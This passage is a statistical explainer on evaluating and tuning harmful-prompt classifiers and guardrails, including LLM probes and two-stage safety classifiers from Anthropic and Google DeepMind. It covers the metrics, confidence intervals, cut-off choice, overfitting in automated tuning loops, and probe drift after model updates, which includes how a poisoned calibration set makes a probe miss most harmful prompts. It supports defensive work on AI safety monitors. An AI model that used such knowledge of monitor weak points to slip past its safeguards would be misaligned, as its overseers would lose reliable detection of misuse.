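About 95% of such test sets would give a sensitivity between 0.78 and 0.92. The 100 harmful prompts cause nine tenths of the variance in balanced accuracy, so adding benign prompts would hardly make the estimate more precise. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) also warns that imbalanced problems need larger test sets. A builder who can choose the mix would do better to collect equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, since 360 prompts split evenly would measure balanced accuracy as precisely as these 1,000.

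In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012), a blood cell classifier's sensitivity on white blood cells had a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.94, which for that task meant anything from "quite bad" to "really good". Narrowing such an interval to a width of less than 0.05 takes hundreds of test cases, and nearly 800 harmful ones if the true sensitivity is 0.85.

Sampling error can also change which cut-off scores best. In the running example, balanced accuracy is 0.01 higher at cut-off 4 than at cut-off 3, but the standard error of that difference is 0.017. If the measured rates are the true ones, a new test set of the same size would reverse the order about 28% of the time. The minimum of sensitivity and specificity would again be highest at cut-off 3 on more than 99% of new test sets, because cut-off 3 leads by a much larger margin on that metric.

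### Why the measured minimum is too low

The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. If the true sensitivity and specificity are equal, there is no true gap, but sampling error almost always produces one, and any gap lowers the minimum. With roughly normal errors, the average shortfall is

0.40 × √(SE of sensitivity² + SE of specificity²)

At cut-off 3 the downward bias is 0.40 × 0.0376 = 0.015, so the measured minimum averages about 0.835 instead of 0.85. With only 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts, it would average 0.82. Balanced accuracy has no such bias, because errors in the two rates cancel on average.

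The shortfall nearly disappears when the true rates are far apart, as at cut-offs 2 and 4, because sampling error hardly ever changes which rate is lower. The measured minimum is therefore biased slightly against balanced classifiers. On the running test set, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.84 and specificity of 0.95 would have an average measured minimum of 0.84, compared with 0.835 for cut-off 3, even though cut-off 3 has the higher true minimum.

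*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes a similar problem, in which sampling error inflates the measured variation in a model's performance between groups. It corrects for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance. The minimum's bias is harder to correct because it depends on the true gap between the two rates, which the builder doesn't know, so it is better to report an interval.

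### Putting an interval on each metric

*The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (Brodersen, Ong, Stephan and Buhmann, 2010) replaces the single figure for balanced accuracy with a probability distribution. The method starts by treating all possible values of sensitivity as equally likely, and does the same for specificity. After TP hits and FN misses, sensitivity follows a beta distribution with parameters TP + 1 and FN + 1. Specificity follows one with parameters TN + 1 and FP + 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so its distribution can be calculated from theirs. At cut-off 3, balanced accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.81 and 0.88.

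Developers often average accuracy over the rounds of cross-validation, in which they repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. According to the MathWorks code page *Computing the posterior balanced accuracy* (2010), this average makes statistical inference difficult and overstates performance when a biased classifier is tested on an imbalanced dataset.

The same two beta distributions give the probability that the minimum exceeds a given value. Both rates must exceed that value, so the builder multiplies their two probabilities. At cut-off 3, the probability that both rates exceed 0.80 is about 0.88, but for 0.85 it is only about 0.22.

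Builders who prefer confidence intervals can combine an interval for each rate. One suitable choice is the Wilson interval, which *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) applies to a reported accuracy of 95% in classifying autism. For a measured rate p on n cases, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the reported accuracy means 57 correct out of 60, the interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%.

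The lower end of the interval for the minimum is the smaller of the lower ends for sensitivity and specificity. If sensitivity is truly the lower rate, this combined bound can be too high only when sensitivity's own bound is too high, which happens about 2.5% of the time. Westphal and Zapf (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons*, use the same reasoning for medical tests that must reach required levels of both sensitivity and specificity. Because a test has to pass on both, they need no correction for checking two rates.

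The upper end does need a correction, because either rate's upper bound could fall below the true minimum. Allowing each a 1.25% chance of error (z = 2.24) keeps the total at 2.5%. For cut-off 3, the interval for the minimum runs from 0.767 to 0.875. The interval extends further below 0.85 than above it because sensitivity, measured on only 100 cases, could be much lower, while specificity limits how high the minimum can be.

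### Choosing the best of many

Picking the highest score biases that score upwards. Suppose ten classifiers all have a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, and their errors on the running test set are independent. The highest measured balanced accuracy averages 0.88, and the highest measured minimum averages 0.86. With only three candidates, the upward bias from picking the highest minimum roughly cancels the downward bias from taking the lower of two noisy measurements. Real candidates tested on the same prompts tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect of picking the highest score. If the ten classifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the highest balanced accuracy averages 0.87.

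Westphal and Zapf simulated how often testing several candidates lets through one that should fail. In a deliberate worst case, passing required more than 0.80 on both sensitivity and specificity, and each of ten candidates had exactly 0.80 on one and was perfect on the other. Without a correction for the number of candidates, at least one passed in 20% or more of the simulated studies, although the intended error rate was 2.5%. In a more realistic simulation, false passes occurred in fewer than 0.5% of studies at nearly all sample sizes, even without a correction.

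The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, which for ten candidates raises z from 1.96 to 2.81. With 100 cases in total, the rate of false passes still reached 10% in the worst case, because the normal approximation is poor in small samples. Westphal and Zapf instead recommend a bootstrap, which draws new test sets at random from the existing cases, keeps all the candidates' verdicts on a case together, and measures how good the best candidate can look by chance. They tried it on breast-cancer data with 15 candidate rules, requiring a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. One rule passed, with a sensitivity of 0.960 (corrected lower bound 0.921) and a specificity of 0.806 (corrected lower bound 0.746).

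### A tuning loop that maximises the minimum

Prisma AIRS, a security service from Palo Alto Networks, lets customers define topics that its guardrail should block or allow. Each definition has a name, a short description and up to five examples. A developer who publishes as cdot65 wrote a command-line tool, first called Daystrom, that used a language model to improve these definitions automatically. The tool mainly optimised min(TPR, TNR), which cdot65's *Metrics & Evaluation* calls "coverage". cdot65 chose this metric because it resists one-sided tuning.

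cdot65's *Core Loop* sets out the steps of the early version:

1. A language model writes a definition of the topic, and the tool installs it in AIRS.
2. The model writes test prompts, some that the guardrail should flag and some harmless ones on neighbouring subjects.
3. AIRS scans the prompts, and the tool calculates sensitivity, specificity and their minimum.
4. The model looks for patterns in the errors and rewrites the description and examples.
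5. The loop repeats until the minimum reaches 90% or 20 rounds have passed, and the tool keeps the best round.

From the second round on, the test mixed new prompts with the previous round's errors and with prompts the guardrail had previously got right.

Version 2.0.0 removed the built-in loop, according to cdot65's *Release Notes*. An outside AI agent, such as Claude Code, now runs separate commands to create, apply, test and revert a definition. The test prompts come from a fixed file. cdot65's *Generate & Evaluate Custom Topic Guardrails* recommends 50 to 100 prompts, half of them on the topic. The agent keeps a change if the minimum improves, and otherwise goes back to the best definition so far. It stops after five rejected changes in a row.

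### How often would a guardrail pass by luck?

Suppose a guardrail has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, and each test has 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts. To reach 90% on both, it must get at least 36 of each 40 right. The binomial distribution gives a probability of 0.263 for one class, so the probability for both is 0.263² = 0.069, or about 7%. Over 20 independent tests, the probability of passing at least once is

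1 − (1 − 0.069)²⁰ = 0.76

If the search ran all 20 rounds, the best measured minimum would average 0.90, even though the true minimum never rose above 0.85.

This calculation assumes that rewriting the definition never changes the true rates, that every round uses new prompts of the same difficulty, and that the guardrail's errors on different prompts are independent. It does not estimate how often the early tool succeeded by luck. That tool reused prompts between rounds, which made the rounds less independent, and requested more new prompts of the kinds the guardrail had got wrong. Both should make a lucky pass less likely. But the model rewrote the definition after seeing the errors, so it could fit the reused prompts without improving on others.

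Larger tests reduce the risk quickly. The next table keeps the same assumptions and the 90% pass mark.

| Prompts per class | True rates 0.85, passes one test | True rates 0.85, passes at least one of 20 | True rates 0.90, passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 76% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% | 34% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 1.3% | 31% |

The last column shows the opposite problem. A guardrail that truly reaches 90% on both rates fails most single tests, because it passes only if chance leaves both measured rates at 90% or above. A builder who wants such guardrails to pass has to set the pass mark below 0.90 or accept repeated tests, and repeated tests let the weaker guardrail through.

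### Does a fixed test file solve the problem?

If the test file is fixed, retesting the same guardrail gives no new chance of passing by luck. Each rewritten definition does add a chance, but a smaller one if it makes mostly the same errors as the last. Under the assumptions above, the chance that at least one of 20 rewrites passes by luck is between 7% and 76%, depending on how similar the definitions are. The later AIRS tool also returns every misclassified prompt to the agent, which can then tailor the description and examples to those prompts.

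Two experiments on other kinds of automatic search suggest different answers about how serious this is. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that compete in machine-learning contests, scored by their percentile rank against human entrants. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. The researchers then scored all candidates on the same data, hid its labels and picked the final entry on a separate set. The average rank rose to 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

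Picking the final entry using the search data worked almost as well. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier stagnation came mainly from noisy, inconsistent scoring, which let candidates with lucky data splits survive, rather than from memorising the data. This supports switching from fresh prompts to a fixed file.

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, found severe overfitting with fixed data. They asked a coding agent for a way to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from its results on 32 of the tasks. For each attempt, the agent saw only one number, the average prediction error across six known models. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the search never used, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

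The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of data behind each score. Six models are so few that an agent can fit them closely even without seeing the individual errors. A file of 80 prompts is larger but still far smaller than most contest datasets, and the AIRS agent sees which prompts it got wrong. A high score on such a file is therefore weak evidence of how the guardrail will perform on new prompts.

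### The minimum as a search signal

The minimum of sensitivity and specificity also gives a search little guidance, because improving the higher rate doesn't change the score. Suppose a guardrail catches 30 of 40 harmful prompts and passes 34 of 40 benign ones, so it scores 0.75. If an agent tries a rewrite that passes 38 benign prompts and still catches 30 harmful ones, the score stays at 0.75.

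| Version | Harmful caught | Benign passed | Minimum | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity × specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 34 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.638 |
| Rewrite A | 30 | 39 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.731 |
| Rewrite B | 31 | 31 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.601 |

Rewrite A fixes five errors and causes none, but an agent that keeps only rewrites that raise the minimum rejects it, because it improves only specificity, the higher rate. Five such rejections in a row would end the AIRS search. The agent keeps Rewrite B, which catches one more harmful prompt but blocks three more benign ones. Rewrite A's extra specificity would have helped later, because the classifier could then flag more prompts before specificity became the lower rate.

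The minimum is a good signal for changes that affect only the lower rate. If sensitivity is the lower rate and rises by 4 points, the minimum rises by 4 and balanced accuracy by only 2. The minimum is less useful when a search can't easily improve the lower rate in one step, or when the change is too small to show up among 40 prompts, where each prompt accounts for 2.5 points.

One remedy is to break ties by the higher rate, so that the agent keeps rewrite A over the current version. But it would still choose B over A, because B's minimum is higher by a single prompt. Adding a fraction w of the higher rate to the minimum avoids this. In the example, A scores higher than B once w is above 0.125. At w = 1 the score is twice the balanced accuracy, but with a small w, a large gain in the higher rate offsets only a small loss in the lower one.

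Another option is a smoother measure, the product of sensitivity and specificity. *A binary PSO based ensemble under-sampling model for rebalancing imbalanced training data* (2025) uses it to guide a search for a better training set. A gain in either rate raises the product, so selecting on it would keep rewrite A. It would also mean rejecting rewrite B. The product penalises unequal rates less than the minimum does, so a builder who needs both rates to be high should check each one before accepting the result.

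Westphal, Zapf and Brannath (2019) describe a final check of this kind in *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints*. A candidate passes only if the lower bounds on its sensitivity and specificity both exceed the required levels, so the minimum acts as a requirement. The investigator may then choose among the passing candidates by a weighted average of the two rates.

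The final check needs prompts that neither the search nor the agent has used. *Tiny Classifier Circuits* (2023) describes an evolutionary search that maximises balanced accuracy, using one part of the data to select which candidates survive each round, a second part to choose the overall winner, and a reserved test set to calculate the reported score. If a builder sees a poor result on the reserved set and resumes tuning, that set has become part of the search, and the next check needs new prompts.

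A builder can test several finalists on the same reserved set by correcting for how many are tested. In simulations with 200 trained models each, Westphal and colleagues found that testing several promising models usually led to a better final choice than testing only the one with the highest balanced accuracy on earlier data. It also raised the chance of proving that a good model met the requirements by up to 30 percentage points. Testing too many finalists makes it harder to identify the best. In one example with 200 test cases, testing 15 finalists worked as well as testing 30.

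The reserved set has to be much larger than 80 prompts. Suppose a single finalist has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the builder wants to show that both exceed 0.85, with at most a 2.5% chance of a false pass. To have a 90% chance of showing this, the builder needs roughly 570 harmful and 570 benign prompts.

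## What should a classifier that blocks live traffic optimise?

Most prompts to a live service are benign, so even a low false-positive rate blocks many legitimate requests. Suppose the classifier in the running example screens a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and each cut-off keeps the sensitivity and specificity it had on the test set. The second column shows the metric used to choose each cut-off on that test set, where 10% of prompts were harmful.

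| Cut-off | Metric that chose it | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Benign blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | 500 | 500 | 0, but possibly 3,300 | 13–100% |
| 2 | F1 | 700 | 300 | 33,300 | 2.1% |
| 3 | Minimum | 850 | 150 | 149,850 | 0.6% |
| 4 | Balanced accuracy | 970 | 30 | 249,750 | 0.4% |

Cut-off 3 blocks 176 benign prompts for each harmful one it catches, and cut-off 2 blocks 48.

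The figure of 0 for cut-off 1 is uncertain because the test set had only 900 benign prompts. If the true false-positive rate were 0.33%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 900 prompts would still be about 5% (0.9967⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and the classifier would block about 3,300 benign prompts in a million. To rule out a rate above 0.05% with the same confidence, a builder would need to test about 6,000 benign prompts and see no false alarms.

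*TWGuard* reports the false-positive rate alongside F1 because its developers had found in deployment that false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. On their test set, 20% of which is harmful, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard gets a better F1 if its "controversial" label counts as unsafe, but its false-positive rate triples to 3.9%. On the million prompts above, that would be about 39,000 false alarms instead of 13,000.

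### The cut-off with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a miss costs C_m, a false alarm costs C_f, and a prompt has probability *p* of being harmful. Letting it pass costs *p*·C_m on average, and blocking it costs (1−*p*)·C_f. Blocking is cheaper when *p*·C_m is larger than (1−*p*)·C_f. If a miss is as bad as *k* false alarms, so that *k* = C_m/C_f, this gives the rule

block if *p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

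The cut-off is 50% when *k* = 1, the same as for accuracy, and 1% when *k* = 99. Balanced accuracy gives the same cut-off as a given *k* only if *k* = (1−π)/π, which is 999 when one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

The same rule applies to the four cut-offs. Moving from cut-off 1 to cut-off 2 catches 200 more harmful prompts and blocks 33,300 more benign ones, or 167 benign prompts for each extra harmful one. The next two moves block 777 and 833 more benign prompts for each extra harmful one caught.

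| A miss is as bad as | Cut-off with the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 167 false alarms | 1 |
| 167 to 777 | 2 |
| 777 to 833 | 3 |
| More than 833 | 4 |

Because there are so few cut-offs to choose from, balanced accuracy picks the one with the lowest weighted error for any *k* above 833, not only at 999. If cut-off 1 really has a false-positive rate of 0.33%, it blocks nearly 7 benign prompts for each harmful one it catches, and a builder who thinks a miss is less serious than blocking those benign prompts should block nothing.

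A rough estimate of *k* is often enough. Values of 10 and 100 both lead to cut-off 1, and 200 and 700 both lead to cut-off 2. The builder can start by asking how many ordinary users it would be acceptable to turn away in order to stop one harmful request.

The choice of metric can determine which of two versions of *TWGuard* to use. One was trained on data with a natural share of harmful prompts (7%) and the other on balanced data.

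| Training data | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% harmful | 0.940 | 0.002 | **0.965** | 0.969 | 0.940 |
| 50% harmful | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.962 | **0.977** | **0.962** |

In a million prompts with 1,000 harmful ones, the version trained on balanced data would catch about 23 more harmful prompts and block about 7,500 more benign ones. So it is the better choice only if a miss is at least as bad as roughly 330 false alarms. This estimate is very uncertain because the two versions differ by only three harmful prompts and four benign ones on the test set.

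### When is a miss the worse error?

A miss can be worse than hundreds of false alarms if the harm would be severe and the user could not easily get equivalent help elsewhere. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Such a block has very low specificity on biology questions and could score poorly on all four metrics if the test set contains many benign ones. It can still have the lowest expected loss if *k* is large enough.

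Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A builder can also make false alarms less harmful. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, Anthropic sends the query to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time, so the user still gets an answer. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 outright refusals, and an answer from a weaker model is a tenth as bad as a refusal. Then *k* rises from 100 to 1,000, and the cut-off that minimises harm in the running example moves from 1 to 4, even though the classifier and its ROC curve stay the same.

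A service that screens for both insults and weapons advice should use a different *k*, and so a different cut-off, for each.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

Many builders find it easier to say how many benign users they are willing to block than to estimate *k*. They can set a maximum false-positive rate α and choose the classifier and cut-off that give the highest sensitivity without exceeding it. This is the *Neyman–Pearson* approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson.

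The best classifier under such a limit flags cases in order of their *likelihood ratio*, highest first. This ratio is how common a case is among harmful prompts divided by how common it is among benign ones. Cases with the highest ratio add the most sensitivity per false alarm, so flagging them first and stopping at the limit gives the highest total sensitivity. If the classifier's score is already fixed, the builder lowers the cut-off until the false-positive rate reaches α. In the running example, a limit of 5% leads to cut-off 2.

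A fixed limit needs no estimate of prevalence, but it still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Cut-off 2 has the lowest expected loss if a miss is as bad as 1.5 to 7 false alarms when 10% of prompts are harmful, and 167 to 777 when 0.1% are. A builder who keeps the 5% limit at both prevalences therefore weights misses about a hundred times more heavily at the lower prevalence. This implied ratio is worth calculating before adopting a limit.

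A cut-off that meets the false-positive limit on a test set may exceed it in use. Suppose a builder has 1,000 benign prompts, wants a false-positive rate of 1%, and sets the cut-off at the tenth-highest score. The true rate then has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. Setting the cut-off at the fifth-highest score gives about 97% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1%, but lowers sensitivity. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites Tong and colleagues for bounds of this kind. The bounds require the calibration prompts to come from the same distribution as the traffic.

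Builders can often set the false-positive limit without labelling any prompts, because nearly all ordinary traffic is benign. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the share of all traffic that a classifier flags is at most 0.1 percentage points above its false-positive rate. That difference hardly matters for a limit of 1%, but with a limit of 0.1%, harmful prompts could make up much of what the classifier flags.

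Results at a fixed false-positive rate are also easier to translate into a workload. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its own responses. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A million benign conversations would produce 10,000 false flags, which may be acceptable for a system that selects cases for review but would be a lot for one that blocks. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss.

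### Scoring the probabilities

If *k* is unknown or likely to change, a builder can evaluate the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions at one cut-off. If those probabilities are calibrated, the builder can apply the rule *p* > 1/(1 + *k*) for any *k* without searching again for the best cut-off.

The *Brier score* is a common measure of such probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for harmful cases and 0 for benign ones. It can be derived from expected cost. Suppose the cut-off is *t*, a miss costs 1−*t* and a false alarm costs *t*, so that *t* is the correct cut-off for those costs. A harmful case with predicted probability *p* is missed whenever *t* is above *p*. Averaged over all values of *t* from 0 to 1, its cost is

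∫ (1−*t*) d*t* from *p* to 1 = (1−*p*)²/2

For a benign case, the average loss is *p*²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss when every cut-off from 0 to 1 counts equally.

That equal weighting is a poor match for rare, serious harm, because only 1% of the weight falls on cut-offs below 0.01, where a miss is worse than 99 false alarms. *Log loss*, which is −ln *p* for a harmful case and −ln(1−*p*) for a benign one, is a similar average with weights of 1/(*t*(1−*t*)), so it weights very low and very high cut-offs much more heavily. When *k* is known, the expected loss at that *k* is more relevant than either average.

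Probabilities calibrated on a test set also need correcting if harmful prompts are more or less common in live traffic. Suppose half the prompts in the test set are harmful, and the classifier gives a prompt a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. If one live prompt in a thousand is harmful, the correction multiplies those odds by 1/999, which gives 0.009, a probability of about 0.9%. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the cut-off for blocking is 1/101, or about 0.99%, so the classifier should let this prompt through.

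Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 prompts with a predicted probability of 1%, about 10 should be harmful, but a count from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. A builder with less data may do better to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate at a few cut-offs and calculate the expected loss from those.

### Anthropic's refusal rates and two-stage screening

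Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the 2025 and 2026 versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. The 2026 version refused 0.05% of queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and would add about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4. In a million queries, the refusals would fall from 3,800 to 500.

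Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a fixed limit of the kind described above in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the cut-offs for most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then measured refusals on production traffic.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
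| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The top row is the older design, and its refusal rate was already far below 0.38%, so most of the improvement since 2025 did not come from adding a second stage. New cut-offs, different training or different traffic could explain it. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems above it in the table, so its clearest benefit is that it uses little compute.

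A refusal rate measures the share of *all* traffic that the system refuses, including harmful requests it was right to block, so it also limits how many harmful requests the system can have caught. If 1,000 in every million queries had been requests for weapons help, refusing 500 would have caught at most half of them. The low refusal rate is possible only if such requests are much rarer than that, or if the system misses many of them.

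The final system first uses a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads activations the language model has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refuses fewer than 1% of the conversations the probe escalates. Anthropic points out that the first stage can have a higher false-positive rate because users don't see its false alarms.

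When the second stage sees only what the first one flags, the overall rates are products:

overall sensitivity = first-stage sensitivity × share of caught harmful cases that the second stage keeps

overall false-positive rate = first-stage false-positive rate × share of false alarms that the second stage keeps

In a two-stage classifier, the second stage cannot catch a harmful prompt that the first stage let through, so the first stage needs high sensitivity. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code actions kept about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and 89% of its correct flags.

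Suppose a second stage with those same shares followed the running example's classifier on the million prompts.

| System | Prompts escalated | Harmful caught | Benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 2 alone | none | 700 | 33,300 |
| Cut-off 3, then second stage | 150,700 | 755 | 7,050 |
| Cut-off 4, then second stage | 250,720 | 862 | 11,750 |

Both two-stage systems catch more harmful prompts than cut-off 2 alone and block far fewer benign ones. Cut-off 4 blocks far too much on its own, but it works well as a first screen if the service has the capacity to run the second stage on a quarter of its traffic. A sensible objective is to maximise sensitivity, subject to an escalation rate the service can handle for the first stage and a limit on refusals for the whole system.

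Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-offs of their earlier two-stage system in a similar way. They lowered the first until it flagged the vast majority of known harmful examples, and set the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The first-stage model used about a third as much compute per input as the second, which processed about 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounts for 0.333/(0.333 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute, as they report. A probe uses almost no compute, so replacing the first stage with a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces relative compute from 0.433 to 0.055. This agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

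### How Google DeepMind weights the errors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose cut-offs and compare classifiers by a weighted average of error rates on several datasets:

- The miss rate on each set of attacks has a weight of 5.
- The false-positive rate on each set of hard benign cases, such as legitimate security questions, has a weight of 2.
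- The false-positive rate on each set of ordinary traffic has a weight of 50.

The weights reflect how rare attacks are, and a judgement that flagging an ordinary prompt is much less acceptable than flagging a legitimate security question. The cut-offs were set on short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so one point of false-positive rate counted as much as 10 points of miss rate. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, then in a million prompts, one point of false-positive rate is about 10,000 false alarms and 10 points of miss rate are 100 missed attacks. A miss therefore counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm. If attacks were ten times rarer, a miss would count about 1,000 times as much under the same weights.

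Kramár and colleagues report four false-positive rates and five miss rates for each of 16 classifiers. The next table averages the rates in each group with equal weight to get one specificity and one sensitivity per classifier. "Rolling attention" probes learn to score short windows of text, and "MultiMax" takes the highest scores in the prompt instead of an average, so a long prompt does not dilute a short harmful passage.

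| Classifier | Weighted error (rank) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | **2.04%** (1st) | 0.885 | 0.913 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% (3rd) | 0.842 | 0.966 | 0.904 | 0.842 |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax | 2.50% (4th) | 0.883 | 0.934 | **0.908** | 0.883 |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax, 20 heads | 4.50% (11th) | 0.901 | 0.898 | 0.900 | **0.898** |

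Each metric ranks a different classifier first. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first on weighted error, the rolling attention probe with MultiMax on balanced accuracy, and the version of that probe with 20 heads (separate scoring units) on the minimum of sensitivity and specificity.

The 20-head probe ranks 11th by weighted error mainly because it flags 6.5% of long ordinary prompts, compared with 0.7% for Flash. On short ordinary prompts the rates are much closer, at 0.4% and 0.3%. Equal averaging hides this difference because long ordinary prompts make up only a quarter of the specificity figure. But the weighted error may exaggerate it by giving both sets a weight of 50, since the long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens and are presumably much rarer than short ones. If long prompts were 1% of ordinary traffic, the 20-head probe would flag 0.46% of that traffic and Flash 0.30%.

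The comparison is also limited because the probes' cut-offs were set for the weighted error, and setting them for balanced accuracy or the minimum might change which classifier ranks first. Some of the datasets are small. The reported percentages imply only 61 multi-turn hard benign conversations, and sampling error on that set alone is as large as the gap between the top two classifiers by balanced accuracy. The published errors also match a weight of 2 for each set of attacks, not the stated 5. Flash ranks first with either weight, but a weight of 5 would move the 20-head probe from 11th to 8th.

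The choice of weights affects both the cut-offs and the ranking. Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. With the original weight, the rolling attention probe with MultiMax had an average sensitivity of 0.757 and a specificity of 0.967, compared with 0.883 and 0.934 afterwards. Flash ranked 8th instead of 1st. Stating the weights lets readers see this judgement, but it is better to choose them before comparing classifiers on the test set.

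They also tried metrics with hard limits on false-positive rates, but found them confusing because a tiny change in the rate could make the score jump. A builder can avoid this by comparing candidates on a smooth weighted error during development and checking the limit at the end.

An automatic search over about 2,500 probe designs minimised the largest of several weighted error rates. This is like maximising the minimum of sensitivity and specificity, but with chosen weights. The search multiplied the false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts by 200 and miss rates by 4, so a false-positive rate of 0.4% counted as much as a miss rate of 20%. The weights steered the search away from equal error rates, which would have blocked far too much traffic.

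Their system can also combine a probe with a language model. It passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Unlike Anthropic's second stage, Flash cannot correct false alarms that score above the upper cut-off, so that cut-off needs to be high.

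### When the underlying model changes

A probe reads the activations of a particular language model, so updating that model can change the probe's scores. Shire and Kim trained probes on the older version of a model, set each cut-off to flag 1% of benign prompts, then ran the same probe and cut-off on the newer version. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them also on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons.

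The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The probes' scores had moved relative to the cut-off, but the probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before, so the area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.0058.

The largest increase in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B v0.1 was replaced by its instruction-tuned version. Sensitivity also rose, from 0.396 to 0.791. Among a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000. Yet balanced accuracy would rise from 0.69 to 0.82, and the minimum of sensitivity and specificity from 0.40 to 0.79. On a balanced test set, accuracy and F1 would rise too. A team that monitored any of these four scores could mistake the failure for an improvement.

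A small shift in scores can have this effect because a strict cut-off is far out in the tail of the benign scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that gives a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase that rate to about 15%.

Updates can also make a classifier too lenient. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from v0.1 to v0.2, the probe's sensitivity fell from 0.738 to 0.365 and its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level. Operators who monitored only user complaints would probably see this as an improvement.

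How often this happens depends on the update. Eight of the ten large increases came from a first group of nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The second group mostly covered updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, and three of its nine comparisons showed a change of a factor of two or more. The groups also used different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the type of update alone.

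A builder who has kept a set of benign prompts can easily restore the false-positive rate by running them through the new model and resetting the cut-off to flag the top 1% of scores. In all nine comparisons in the first group, this brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It requires no new labels. Restoring the cut-off that maximises balanced accuracy, or the minimum of sensitivity and specificity, would also require labelled harmful prompts.

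Restoring the false-positive rate doesn't guarantee the old sensitivity. In the Mistral-7B v0.1 example, sensitivity was 0.396 before the update and 0.351 after the reset, so a builder still needs some harmful prompts to measure sensitivity. The builder also has to protect the stored benign prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 benign prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new cut-off was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.
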